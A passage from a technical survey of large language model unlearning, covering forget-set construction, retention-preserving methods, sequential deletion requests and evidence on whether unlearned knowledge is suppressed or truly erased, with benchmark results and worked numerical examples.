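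Kim and colleagues' remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for facts about a person, splits the replies into single facts, follows up on details and drops any answer the model doesn't give consistently. With gradient ascent on TOFU, this kept the probability of answers meant to be retained at 0.621, compared with 0.331 for the benchmark's own forget set, though answers meant to be forgotten also stayed somewhat more probable (0.372 against 0.303). By their own count, 54 percent of the resulting forget set still concerned things the model hadn't learned, compared with 91 percent when a language model recalled facts freely.

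### Entangled facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's links to other facts predict whether it survives. They drew one graph for the Harry Potter books and one for Wikipedia articles on US senators, linking names that appear together. Each prompt then gets an entanglement score:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

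where $\text{freq}(n)$ counts how often the prompt mentions the name $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions a central figure and someone two links away scores $1+0.72=1.72$.

Before unlearning, models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights recalled high-scoring facts more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, which trains the model on generic replacements, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, they turned negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. A plausible reason is that entangled facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. Before any unlearning, a simple classifier used the scores to predict which facts would leak. Its best result was 0.83 (chance is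 0.5), which is good enough to decide which facts to check first.

Shah and colleagues also reworded prompts to change their scores without changing the question, and recall moved in the direction the correlations predict. They take this as proof of causation, but the evidence is mixed. After gradient ascent, recall started at 0.37 for the high-scoring prompts and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones, the reverse of what a negative correlation implies. The score also describes a prompt rather than a fact, and a prompt with more names may simply contain more clues.

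### Unlearning from little more than a name

Another drawback of a detailed forget set is that Brekke has to give the company the information it should lose. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Geometric Unlearning, that needs only the name. It first collects activations from prompts that make the model refuse or express uncertainty, and finds their average and the few directions in which they vary most. It then places the name in many invented prompts and trains the model so that its activations around the name resemble the collected ones.

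One loss pulls these activations toward the average. The other penalizes the part that lies outside the chosen directions. If $z$ is the difference from the average and $z_{\text{out}}$ is the part outside, the second loss is

$$L_{\text{fold}}=2\,\frac{\|z_{\text{out}}\|^2}{\|z\|^2}.$$

With $z=(3,\,4)$ and only the first dimension allowed, the loss is $2\times16/25=1.28$. To protect other people, training also keeps the model's predictions steady on invented names, including some that resemble the target. Tan and colleagues report strong suppression with little other damage on TOFU and on a benchmark of personal information. But because a name specifies only a person, the method cannot separate the profile's facts from the encyclopedia's. It therefore suits a request to forget Brekke altogether, but not one to forget only the profile.

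### What the model should still infer

Cong and colleagues start from the opposite end and ask what the model would still predict without the record. They treat unlearning as a correction to each answer's probability. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_R$ for the retrained one, the exact correction for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$\Delta(y,x)=\log p_0(y\mid x)-\log p_R(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the original model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.9 and "Oslo" 0.1, and a model that had seen only the encyclopedia would give 0.6 and 0.4. The corrections, which are the differences in natural log probability, are 0.41 and −1.39. Subtracting them lowers the probability of "Bergen" to 0.6 but doesn't rule it out.

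Nobody has $p_R$ without retraining, so their method, EASE, estimates the correction with two small assistants made from the original model. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it. The compensation assistant learns only those similar retained examples. Both learn to make flat predictions on the rest of the retain set. For each possible next token, EASE computes

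$$z_{\text{EASE}}=z_0-\beta^-z^-+\beta^+z^+,$$

where $z_0$, $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the logits of the original model, the deletion assistant and the compensation assistant, and the two $\beta$ values set the strengths. What both assistants learned roughly cancels, which leaves the contribution of the forget set alone.

If the estimated correction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every answer, ignoring any constant shared by all answers, each probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the right one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, "Bergen" would end up between 0.49 and 0.73. The theorem doesn't show how large the error is in practice. EASE had the best overall score in five of six TOFU settings, and on questions with mixed evidence it leaked 22.2 percent less than ULD, an earlier method that also corrects logits. But TOFU's fictional authors have few facts in common, so DUSK would be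 a harder test.

Posterior correction is the right standard for the profile but not for the compounds, because a model retrained without the data might still infer how to make them.

### Which target a score measures

TOFU can't separate the first three targets. Each author appears only in the 20 questions about that author, so removing the records, removing the facts and removing the person are nearly the same task. WMDP measures only the capability.

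In Brekke's case, five groups of questions would show whether a method removed the record, the person or the capability. They cover the profile's exact wording, facts found only in the profile, the birthplace that the encyclopedia also gives, other facts about Brekke from elsewhere, and the chemistry of the compounds. Removing the record should lower accuracy on the first two groups and leave the rest at the retrained model's level. Removing the person should lower accuracy on the first four, and removing the capability should lower it mainly on the fifth. If a method meant to remove records also lowers accuracy on the fourth group, the drop in accuracy on the second is evidence that the model has forgotten the person.

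DUSK already supplies the first three groups, and the experiment with omitted TOFU facts supplies the fourth, but both test knowledge that the model learned through fine-tuning. The fake biographies for GPT-2 suggest a way to avoid this limitation. Researchers could train a small model from scratch on text in which they control how many documents contain each fact, then retrain it without each target in turn.

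## Keeping everything else, for one request and for many

Chew and colleagues proved that forgetting pretrained knowledge always means losing some other knowledge, which suggests that no method can avoid all damage. In practice, though, much of the damage comes from poor training data, badly aimed updates or poor settings, and fixing these can improve both forgetting and retention.

### The retain weight

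Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

A larger $\lambda$ slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but no fixed value is guaranteed to prevent it. Many methods replace the second term with a KL penalty. Unlike ordinary training, this penalty doesn't reward the model for predicting the retain text better than the original model did.

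Zhang and colleagues tried a range of retain weights with NPO. Raising the weight improved both forgetting and utility at first, but raising it further hurt forgetting. The early gain probably occurred because some retain training keeps the model fluent, as the retrained model is. A very large weight probably holds the model so close to the original that it still gives the unwanted answers.

### When a forget step harms retention

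Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_f$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r$. The step therefore harms retention when the dot product is negative, which means that the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. Projection removes the part of $g_f$ that causes the harm:

$$g_f'=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r.$$

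Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_f=(2,\,1)$ and $g_r=(-1,\,1)$. The dot product is −1, and the projected gradient is $(1.5,\,1.5)$. The table shows the effect of one step with $\eta=0.1$.

| Gradient followed | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient alone, $(2,\,1)$ | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Sum of both with $\lambda=1$, $(1,\,2)$ | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Projected forget gradient, $(1.5,\,1.5)$ | −0.45 | 0 |

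Here projection protects the retain set and loses only a tenth of the forgetting. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, projection would leave no update, because any small step toward forgetting would harm the retain set. The calculation holds only for small steps and only for the text used to compute $g_r$.

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, measured the angles between the gradients for three goals as a Llama model with 3 billion weights began to forget the Harry Potter books. The goals were forgetting the books while keeping general ability, keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and resisting adversarial prompts. The cosine similarities were only 0.04 to 0.08, so a step toward one goal hardly helped or hurt the others. When they rewrote all the training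 text as questions and answers, the gradients became much more similar, though part of that rise may reflect the shared format. Their first goal also mixes forgetting with retention, so the figures don't show how strongly those two conflict.

### A limit on damage instead of a fixed weight

A developer can also set a limit on the retain loss and forget as much as possible within it:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le\epsilon.$$

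A primal-dual method solves this by alternating between two updates. One trains the model's weights on the usual sum with the current $\lambda$. The other adjusts $\lambda$ itself:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(L_{\text{retain}}-\epsilon)\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\rho=5$, a retain loss of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 2.5. If the loss then drops to 0.1, $\lambda$ falls to 2. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* combines this approach with its loss for flattening the logits. The developer chooses a limit on damage, which is easier to interpret than a weight, but the limit still covers only the retain set.

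### Sparing ordinary words

Much of the text in a forget set is ordinary grammar that the model needs elsewhere. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, sort the words in each answer into unwanted and general ones. In one version, a small language model predicts each word from its context, and the words it gets right count as general. In the other, ChatGPT sorts them.

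Sorting words into unwanted and general ones was not enough alone to preserve utility. On TOFU's 5 percent task, ten epochs of NPO cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model still lost 74 percent of its utility, because the general words also became less likely. They therefore added ordinary training on the general words. They also replaced NPO with a loss that directly lowers the logits of unwanted words, since a word's probability can fall just because the logits of other words rise. With both changes, the model kept most of its utility, and its forget quality was comparable to NPO's.

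Another way to sort the tokens is to check which ones the model can forget without harming retention. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the conflict of a token $i$ as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\Big[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total retain loss, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^{\,i}$ is the forget loss on that token and $\ell_f^{\min}$ is the lowest value that loss can take. The conflict is small if some set of weights suppresses the token and still does nearly as well as possible on the retain set. It is large for words such as "the".

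Calculating $\kappa_i$ exactly would take a separate training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues' method, ATWU, instead learns a direction $w$ and gives each token the weight $\sigma(w\cdot h)$, where $h$ is the token's activation. Training alternates between updating $w$ and updating the model, and a penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen value so that the weights don't all go to zero. They report a better balance of forgetting and retention with four forget losses.

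For the chemist Tove Brekke, this criterion could separate the magazine profile from the encyclopedia. If the retain set includes the encyclopedia entry, suppressing the birthplace, "Bergen", raises the retain loss, so the word should get a low weight. The criterion does not protect the birthplace if the entry is missing.

### Updates that stay out of the retained subspace

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, $BA$. The matrix $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers, typically 8 to 64, and $B$ converts these into a change in the output. Ideally, the addition would change the output a lot on forget-set text and hardly at all on other text. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, use this aim to choose the starting point. They record the layer's outputs $h=W_0x$ on both kinds of text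 and calculate

$$C=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}[hh^{\top}]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}[hh^{\top}].$$

The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are directions in which forget-set outputs are large and retain-set outputs are small. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the average squared outputs along the two axes are 4 and 5 on the forget set, and 0.5 and 8 on the retain set. Without the retain term, the second axis would rank first. With $\beta=0.3$, the axes score 2.65 and 1.1, so training starts with the first axis.

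The ReGLU method then adds the penalty $\|B^{\top}P\|^2$ during training, where the columns of $P$ are the main directions of the retain-set outputs. The penalty is zero when every change the addition makes to the layer's output is perpendicular to those directions.

On WMDP, GradDiff with ordinary LoRA cut Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity from 54.6 to 47.7 percent. ReGLU cut it to 35.1 percent, and the best rival low-rank method to 38.1. All versions had to keep at least 95 percent of the original MMLU score. ReGLU's starting point and penalty each cut accuracy to about 40 percent when used alone. ReGLU still left biology accuracy at 41.8 percent, much higher than RMU left it in 2024.

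On TOFU, ReGLU's best version passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the 1 and 10 percent tasks with Llama-2-7B but failed badly on the 5 percent task. The pass on the 10 percent task looks fragile, because no run in the paper's tests of different settings exceeded 0.05. In those tests, cybersecurity accuracy was 38.2 percent with $\beta=0.1$, 30.1 percent with $\beta=0.3$ and 42.6 percent with $\beta=0.7$, so a moderate emphasis on retention produced the most forgetting, similar to the NPO result.

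Other methods replace the penalty with a strict rule. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) collects the main directions of the retain-set inputs to a layer in a matrix $U$ and removes them before the addition acts, so that in effect

$$\Delta W=BA\,(I-UU^{\top}).$$

The update then has no effect on any input made up entirely of those directions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a similar rule. These methods restrict which inputs the update responds to, while ReGLU restricts the directions it writes to. The protection covers only knowledge that uses directions found in the sample of retained text.

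### Drawing the boundary with data

A better retain set can help as much as a better method. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets. They built a training and test set called SUITE on four real topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question elicits it, including reversed questions and indirect ones that don't name the topic.

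The questions the model should still answer range from topics closely related to the forget set, such as the shuttle Challenger's first flight, to distant ones. Some share only a word with the forget set, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, and others share only the form of the question. The test set uses questions that are not in the training set and adds more distant topics.

To measure the effect of the data, Peleg and colleagues also made a narrower training set that contained only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in percent. JensUn is an earlier method that trains toward a refusal, and JensUn++ is the group's improved version. PDU is the primal-dual method from *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*.

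| Method | Facts still recoverable, narrow training | Retained accuracy | Facts still recoverable, SUITE training | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

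With the better data, GradDiff, PDU and both versions of JensUn improved at both forgetting and retention. This is good evidence that much of the apparent conflict between the two came from a badly drawn boundary. RMU failed with either set, perhaps because Li and colleagues designed it for documents about a whole subject rather than short questions about 25 facts. After narrow training, the models produced by most methods couldn't answer a question about the letters in the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues tuned all the methods on this topic and model, and the training questions resemble the test questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

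They also found that methods trained to match the original model's predictions on the retain set did less damage than methods trained on the correct answers. JensUn++ does this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the KL divergence. It uses the same measure to train toward a refusal on the forget set, and rescales the forget loss during training so that neither gradient dominates:

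$$\alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon},$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the logits and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, $\alpha$ is about 0.1.

### Mixing finished models instead of tuning again

Developers still have to find good settings for most methods. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the training loss kept falling while test performance first improved and then got worse, so developers can't use the loss to choose $\lambda$ or a stopping point. They have to train and test repeatedly, and the best settings often don't carry over to another model.

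Their alternative is to mix the weights of models that already exist. EfficientSoup needs the original model $\theta_0$ and two unlearned models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which may differ only in their random seed. It first looks for the best share $a$ in

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1,$$

narrowing the range in a few steps, and then mixes the result with $\theta_2$ in the same way. The first mix only scales down the change that unlearning made, so its success suggests that single runs tend to go too far.

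Each candidate gets a score based on how much text from the forget and retain sets someone can extract from it. On small TOFU models, this check takes a few seconds, compared with 10 to 37 minutes for a training run. The table compares EfficientSoup with seven rounds of tuning on the 10 percent task with Llama-3.1-8B. The original model has a quality score of 5.3 on this task.

| Method | Quality, tuned | Quality, EfficientSoup | GPU-hours, tuned | GPU-hours, EfficientSoup |
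|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 6.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| NPO | 6.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| SimNPO | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |

Mixing consistently saves a lot of time, though it saves little for a developer who would have stopped after two rounds of tuning. It improves quality substantially only for GradDiff. On WMDP, EfficientSoup raised GradDiff's MMLU accuracy from 44.4 to 49.3 percent with slightly more forgetting, but this recovered only part of the ability lost from the original model, which had 58.5 percent. Mixing also made some models more resistant to relearning and others less.

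A second version, PerformanceSoup, is for developers who have already tuned many models. It averages them, giving better models more weight and dropping any that make the mix worse. This adds less than 2 percent to the computing time on TOFU.

### One large batch or a stream of requests

A developer can process deletion requests together or one at a time. In a batch, the forget loss covers every target at once, as in NPO's tests on up to 90 percent of TOFU's authors. When requests are processed one at a time, each update starts from the previously updated model, usually without access to earlier forget sets. *ICCU* adds that the final behaviour should not depend on the order of the requests.

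In the original MUSE tests of 2024, unlearning methods of the time preserved less of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the forget set grew and as requests followed one another. Later work suggests that a stream of requests does more damage than the same requests handled separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared a stream with unlearning each target separately, starting afresh each time. At similar levels of forgetting, each request in the stream reduced utility more, and the gap widened as the stream went on.

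In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, and accuracy on retained material dropped sharply within 25 requests. They attribute this partly to unstable updates and the gradual drift of the weights, and partly to overlap between requests. Different forget sets share many ordinary words, and each request lowers the probabilities of those words again. If every request multiplied the probability of a common word by 0.9, 25 requests would reduce it to 7 percent of its starting value.

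Earlier targets can come back as well, because a new update can change how the model responds to old forget-set questions. Retain training may restore an old answer, and a new forget step may push it down further than necessary. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to prevent both. A layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, so an update $\Delta W$ changes its output by $\Delta W x$. Their method, COP, stores the main directions of earlier forget-set inputs as the columns of a matrix $V$ and removes them from every later gradient $G$:

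$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

Suppose the protected direction is $(1,\,0)$, an old input is $(2,\,0)$ and the gradient for one output is $(0.4,\,0.3)$. Without projection, a step of size 0.1 changes that output by −0.08. Projection turns the gradient into $(0,\,0.3)$, so the output stays the same. COP also projects the retain gradient, so retain training can't undo old deletions along the protected directions.

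The protection is only approximate, because COP keeps at most 256 new directions per layer for each request. Eight requests at that maximum could also use up all the free directions in many layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model, because those layers take inputs of 2,048 numbers.

### O3 and SSU

O3, from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, leaves the original weights frozen. It trains one LoRA addition to refuse or give random answers, and a penalty keeps the directions for each new request perpendicular to those of the previous one. For each request, it also trains a detector that measures how closely a question resembles the forget set. The detectors give a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the layer computes

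$$h'=Wh+w(x)\,ABh.$$

An unrelated question gets a weight near zero and an almost unchanged answer, so O3 needs no retain set.

Gao and colleagues tested O3 on Llama-2-7B with TOFU's 1, 5 and 10 percent forget sets as three successive requests. After the third, accuracy on the last forget set had fallen from 85.3 to 15.5 percent, while accuracy on retained authors had fallen only from 85.8 to 84.9 percent. GradDiff lowered accuracy on the forget set about as much but reduced accuracy on retained authors to 19 percent. O3 was less effective at removing the ability to classify users' requests, with accuracy on the third target falling only from 99.9 to 40.6 percent.

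SSU (stable sequential unlearning), from *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), unlearns one book at a time by subtracting a task vector from the model's weights. While learning each vector, it adds random labels to strengthen the forgetting and uses gradients to limit which weights change. It is slow on long sequences of books; *SUV* (2025) estimated that 500 would take about a week and ran SSU on only 50.

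Belieni and colleagues compared several methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using five requests to forget two TOFU authors each. ALKN, the method from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, uses task vectors and steers the changes for each request toward different weights.

| Method | Utility after one request | Utility after five | Word overlap on all forgotten authors after five |
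|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| NPO with COP | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Refusals | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Refusals with COP | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| O3 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| ALKN | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The result for refusals is the strongest evidence for COP, because utility stayed much higher while word overlap barely rose. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model also forgot less, which may explain part of the gain in utility. O3 kept the most utility, but it still predicted 91 percent of the tokens in forgotten answers correctly when given the preceding words. On real people from the RWKU benchmark, O3's utility fell from 0.50 to 0.06. Most other methods ended with higher utility than the original model there, because their retain training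 included some of the questions in the utility test. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not test relearning.

### Joint and sequential results, and the longest stream

Peleg and colleagues ran SUITE's four topics both ways. The table shows the sequential results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in percent, averaged over the topics.

| Method | Facts still recoverable | Gibberish answers on the forgotten topics | Retained accuracy |
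|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 |
| GradDiff | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 51.8 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 |

With JensUn++, none of the facts from the first three topics had returned after the fourth was unlearned, so earlier targets don't always come back. Across three models, unlearning all the topics jointly left 0 to 10 percent of the facts recoverable, slightly worse than the roughly 3 percent after sequential unlearning. But joint unlearning preserved retained accuracy better, with changes of −1.8 to +0.6 points, compared with a loss of 1 to 3 points in the sequential runs. So for four topics with a carefully built retain set, the order of processing matters less than the method.

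Xu and colleagues tested a stream of 300 requests, whereas earlier studies typically had fewer than ten. Their method, FIT, first drops passages that repeat earlier requests. It then chooses among six standard methods based on how strongly the model's loss depends on the new text, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. Two scores measure how closely the model matches a retrained one on the forget and retain sets, with 1 as a perfect match.

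| Method, Llama-3-8B | Forget and retain scores after 60 requests | After 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| GradDiff | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.48 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

FIT's advantage appears only in the second half of the stream. At the end, its MMLU accuracy was 65.6 percent, close to the retrained model's 66.0, but it differed noticeably from that model on the benchmark's own material. ALKN's result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Belieni and colleagues, where it collapsed after five requests, so how methods rank on a stream of requests probably depends heavily on the benchmark and the tuning.

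The 300 requests also contained little text, since the whole benchmark has only 600 short synthetic items. *ICCU* expects developers to collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. With monthly rounds, 300 updates would last 25 years, but each would have to cover every deletion request from that month.

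## What changes inside the model

An unlearned model that no longer names Carmen Montenegro's genre may have lost the fact, or may still store it without using it. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone, because models with nearly identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds. They have therefore compared the insides of models before and after unlearning. They examine individual weights, measure which words in a prompt most affect the answer, compare activations layer by layer, and build toy networks small enough to understand completely.

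An unlearning method can change the value vectors in the feed-forward layers, which alters the stored content. It can instead change the coefficients that multiply those vectors, which leaves the content in place but stops the layer from adding it to its output.

### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used the tokens that value vectors promote to find vectors that each represent one concept. For example, one vector in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-chat promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". The model has 352,256 value vectors, so the researchers dropped 30 percent using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector expressed a concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand.

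The researchers then added random noise to one candidate vector at a time. They kept a vector only if the model's answers changed for the concept linked to it and stayed similar for other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors in two models, Llama and OLMo, each with 7 billion weights.

Gradient ascent, preference optimization and other existing methods stopped the models from writing about a concept but barely changed its vector. Damaging the vector directly removed the knowledge. Adversarial prompts that got around the unlearning also raised the vector's coefficient, which is consistent with the content still being there. But the test covers only concepts with a clear vector of their own, and a single author's genre may not have one.

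A second experiment tried to reverse unlearning one part at a time. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used GradDiff and DPO to unlearn ten concepts in each of the same two models. They then restored one kind of component to its original state, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{distance from the original logits after restoring}}{\text{distance before restoring}},$$

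where distance is the mean squared difference. Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave over 0.9 at best.

This is good evidence that the value vectors in the late layers still work. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned model retains the facts, because the restored coefficients come from the original model, which has already computed the answer by that point. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) has the same problem. Sharma and Trivedi gave fine-tuned models their predecessors' activations partway through the network, which brought back the old behaviour and unlearned knowledge. They point out that this doesn't prove the change lies in the replaced layers, since the later layers may be unable to override what they receive.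 *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that restoring the original model's features in image classifiers brought back forgotten classes, even after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

If the stored content survives, something else must be suppressing the answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used gradient ascent, GradDiff, DPO, NPO and RMU to unlearn facts about celebrities from a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They estimated each neuron's influence on the answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative result means the neuron suppresses it. In most cases, suppression grew much more than support fell.

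They then added a penalty to GradDiff that discourages new suppression. Both versions cut accuracy on the forget set to zero. After further training on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on the remaining nine-tenths rose to 48 percent with plain GradDiff and 15 percent with the penalty. On a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 28 and 5 percent. These results support the idea that suppression makes forgetting fragile, though NPO without the penalty did nearly as well on Llama, at 18 percent.

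### Which words drive the answer

UNPACT, from Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, needs no access to the weights or activations. It removes one token $x_i$ from the prompt $x$ and measures how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls:

$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},\,y).$$

The tokens with the largest positive values are the key tokens. In one example, a model answered correctly that health staff in Scotland had accepted a 6.5 percent pay rise, and its key tokens included "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7 percent and no longer relied on those words.

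The researchers compared six methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each with two kinds of retain loss, plus task vectors and RMU. They used two Llama models and a Qwen model, with 7 to 14 billion weights. The table shows how often the key tokens stayed largely the same after unlearning, averaged over the methods.

| Material | Questions still answered correctly | Questions now answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
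| BBC news | 69% | 35% |
| Harry Potter | 50% | 28% |
| WMDP biology | 24% | 18% |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by breaking the link between key words and the answer. But after unlearning, the key words are those that support the model's new answer, and the words that support "7 percent" could easily differ from those that supported "6.5 percent". The contrast is also small on WMDP.

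Their stronger evidence is that rewording the prompt, without changing the weights, recovered 51 percent of the forgotten answers on news, 31 percent on Harry Potter and 54 percent on WMDP. Sampling several answers to the original prompt recovered 34, 15 and 31 percent. The 54 percent for WMDP is probably too high, because the researchers tried several wordings per question and some would produce the right letter by chance. Testing a retrained model with the same number of tries would show how much of the recovery is guessing.

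In over-forgetting, by contrast, every word in the prompt lost its influence, and the collapsed model produced the same kind of nonsense whatever the question was. The researchers attribute this to losses that penalize ordinary words along with the ones that carry the fact.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If unlearning acts mainly on late layers, activations in the earlier layers should stay about the same. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), using TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on this data, used DPO with refusals to unlearn two of the fictional authors, and compared activations for the same questions before and after unlearning. Cosine similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and dropped only in the late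 ones.

The forgetting also spread between languages. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. The researchers suggest that the languages share a representation in the middle of the network, and that unlearning mostly blocks the later step that turns it into words.

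However, high similarity is weak evidence that a fact survives. Suppose an activation is $(10,\,1)$ and only the second number encodes Montenegro's genre. Setting that number to zero erases the fact, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.995. Conversely, rotating every activation by 90 degrees would lower the similarity to zero without losing any information, although the later layers could no longer use it.

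Xiang and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't show whether a model is retrieving a fact, and even unrelated questions had high similarity in their models. However, when they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the activations for Chinese questions before and after unlearning formed separate groups as early as layer 10. The activations after unlearning also didn't return to where they had been before the model learned about the authors. This fits a finding in Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal representations.

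An intervention provides better evidence that the knowledge survives unlearning. The researchers used questions about other authors to estimate the general shift that unlearning causes, then reversed that shift in the unlearned model. This recovered about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, while random shifts recovered much less. Because the estimate came from questions about other authors, it can't have supplied the missing facts. The recovery figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the forget set.

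### Toy networks with known features

Nobody knows exactly how a fact should look in a language model's weights. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) avoid this problem by studying a tiny network that compresses 16 known features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Two features, A and B, point in opposite directions, so removing B's direction from the compressed numbers also removes A. The researchers first trained the network to stop reconstructing B by changing only its output stage.

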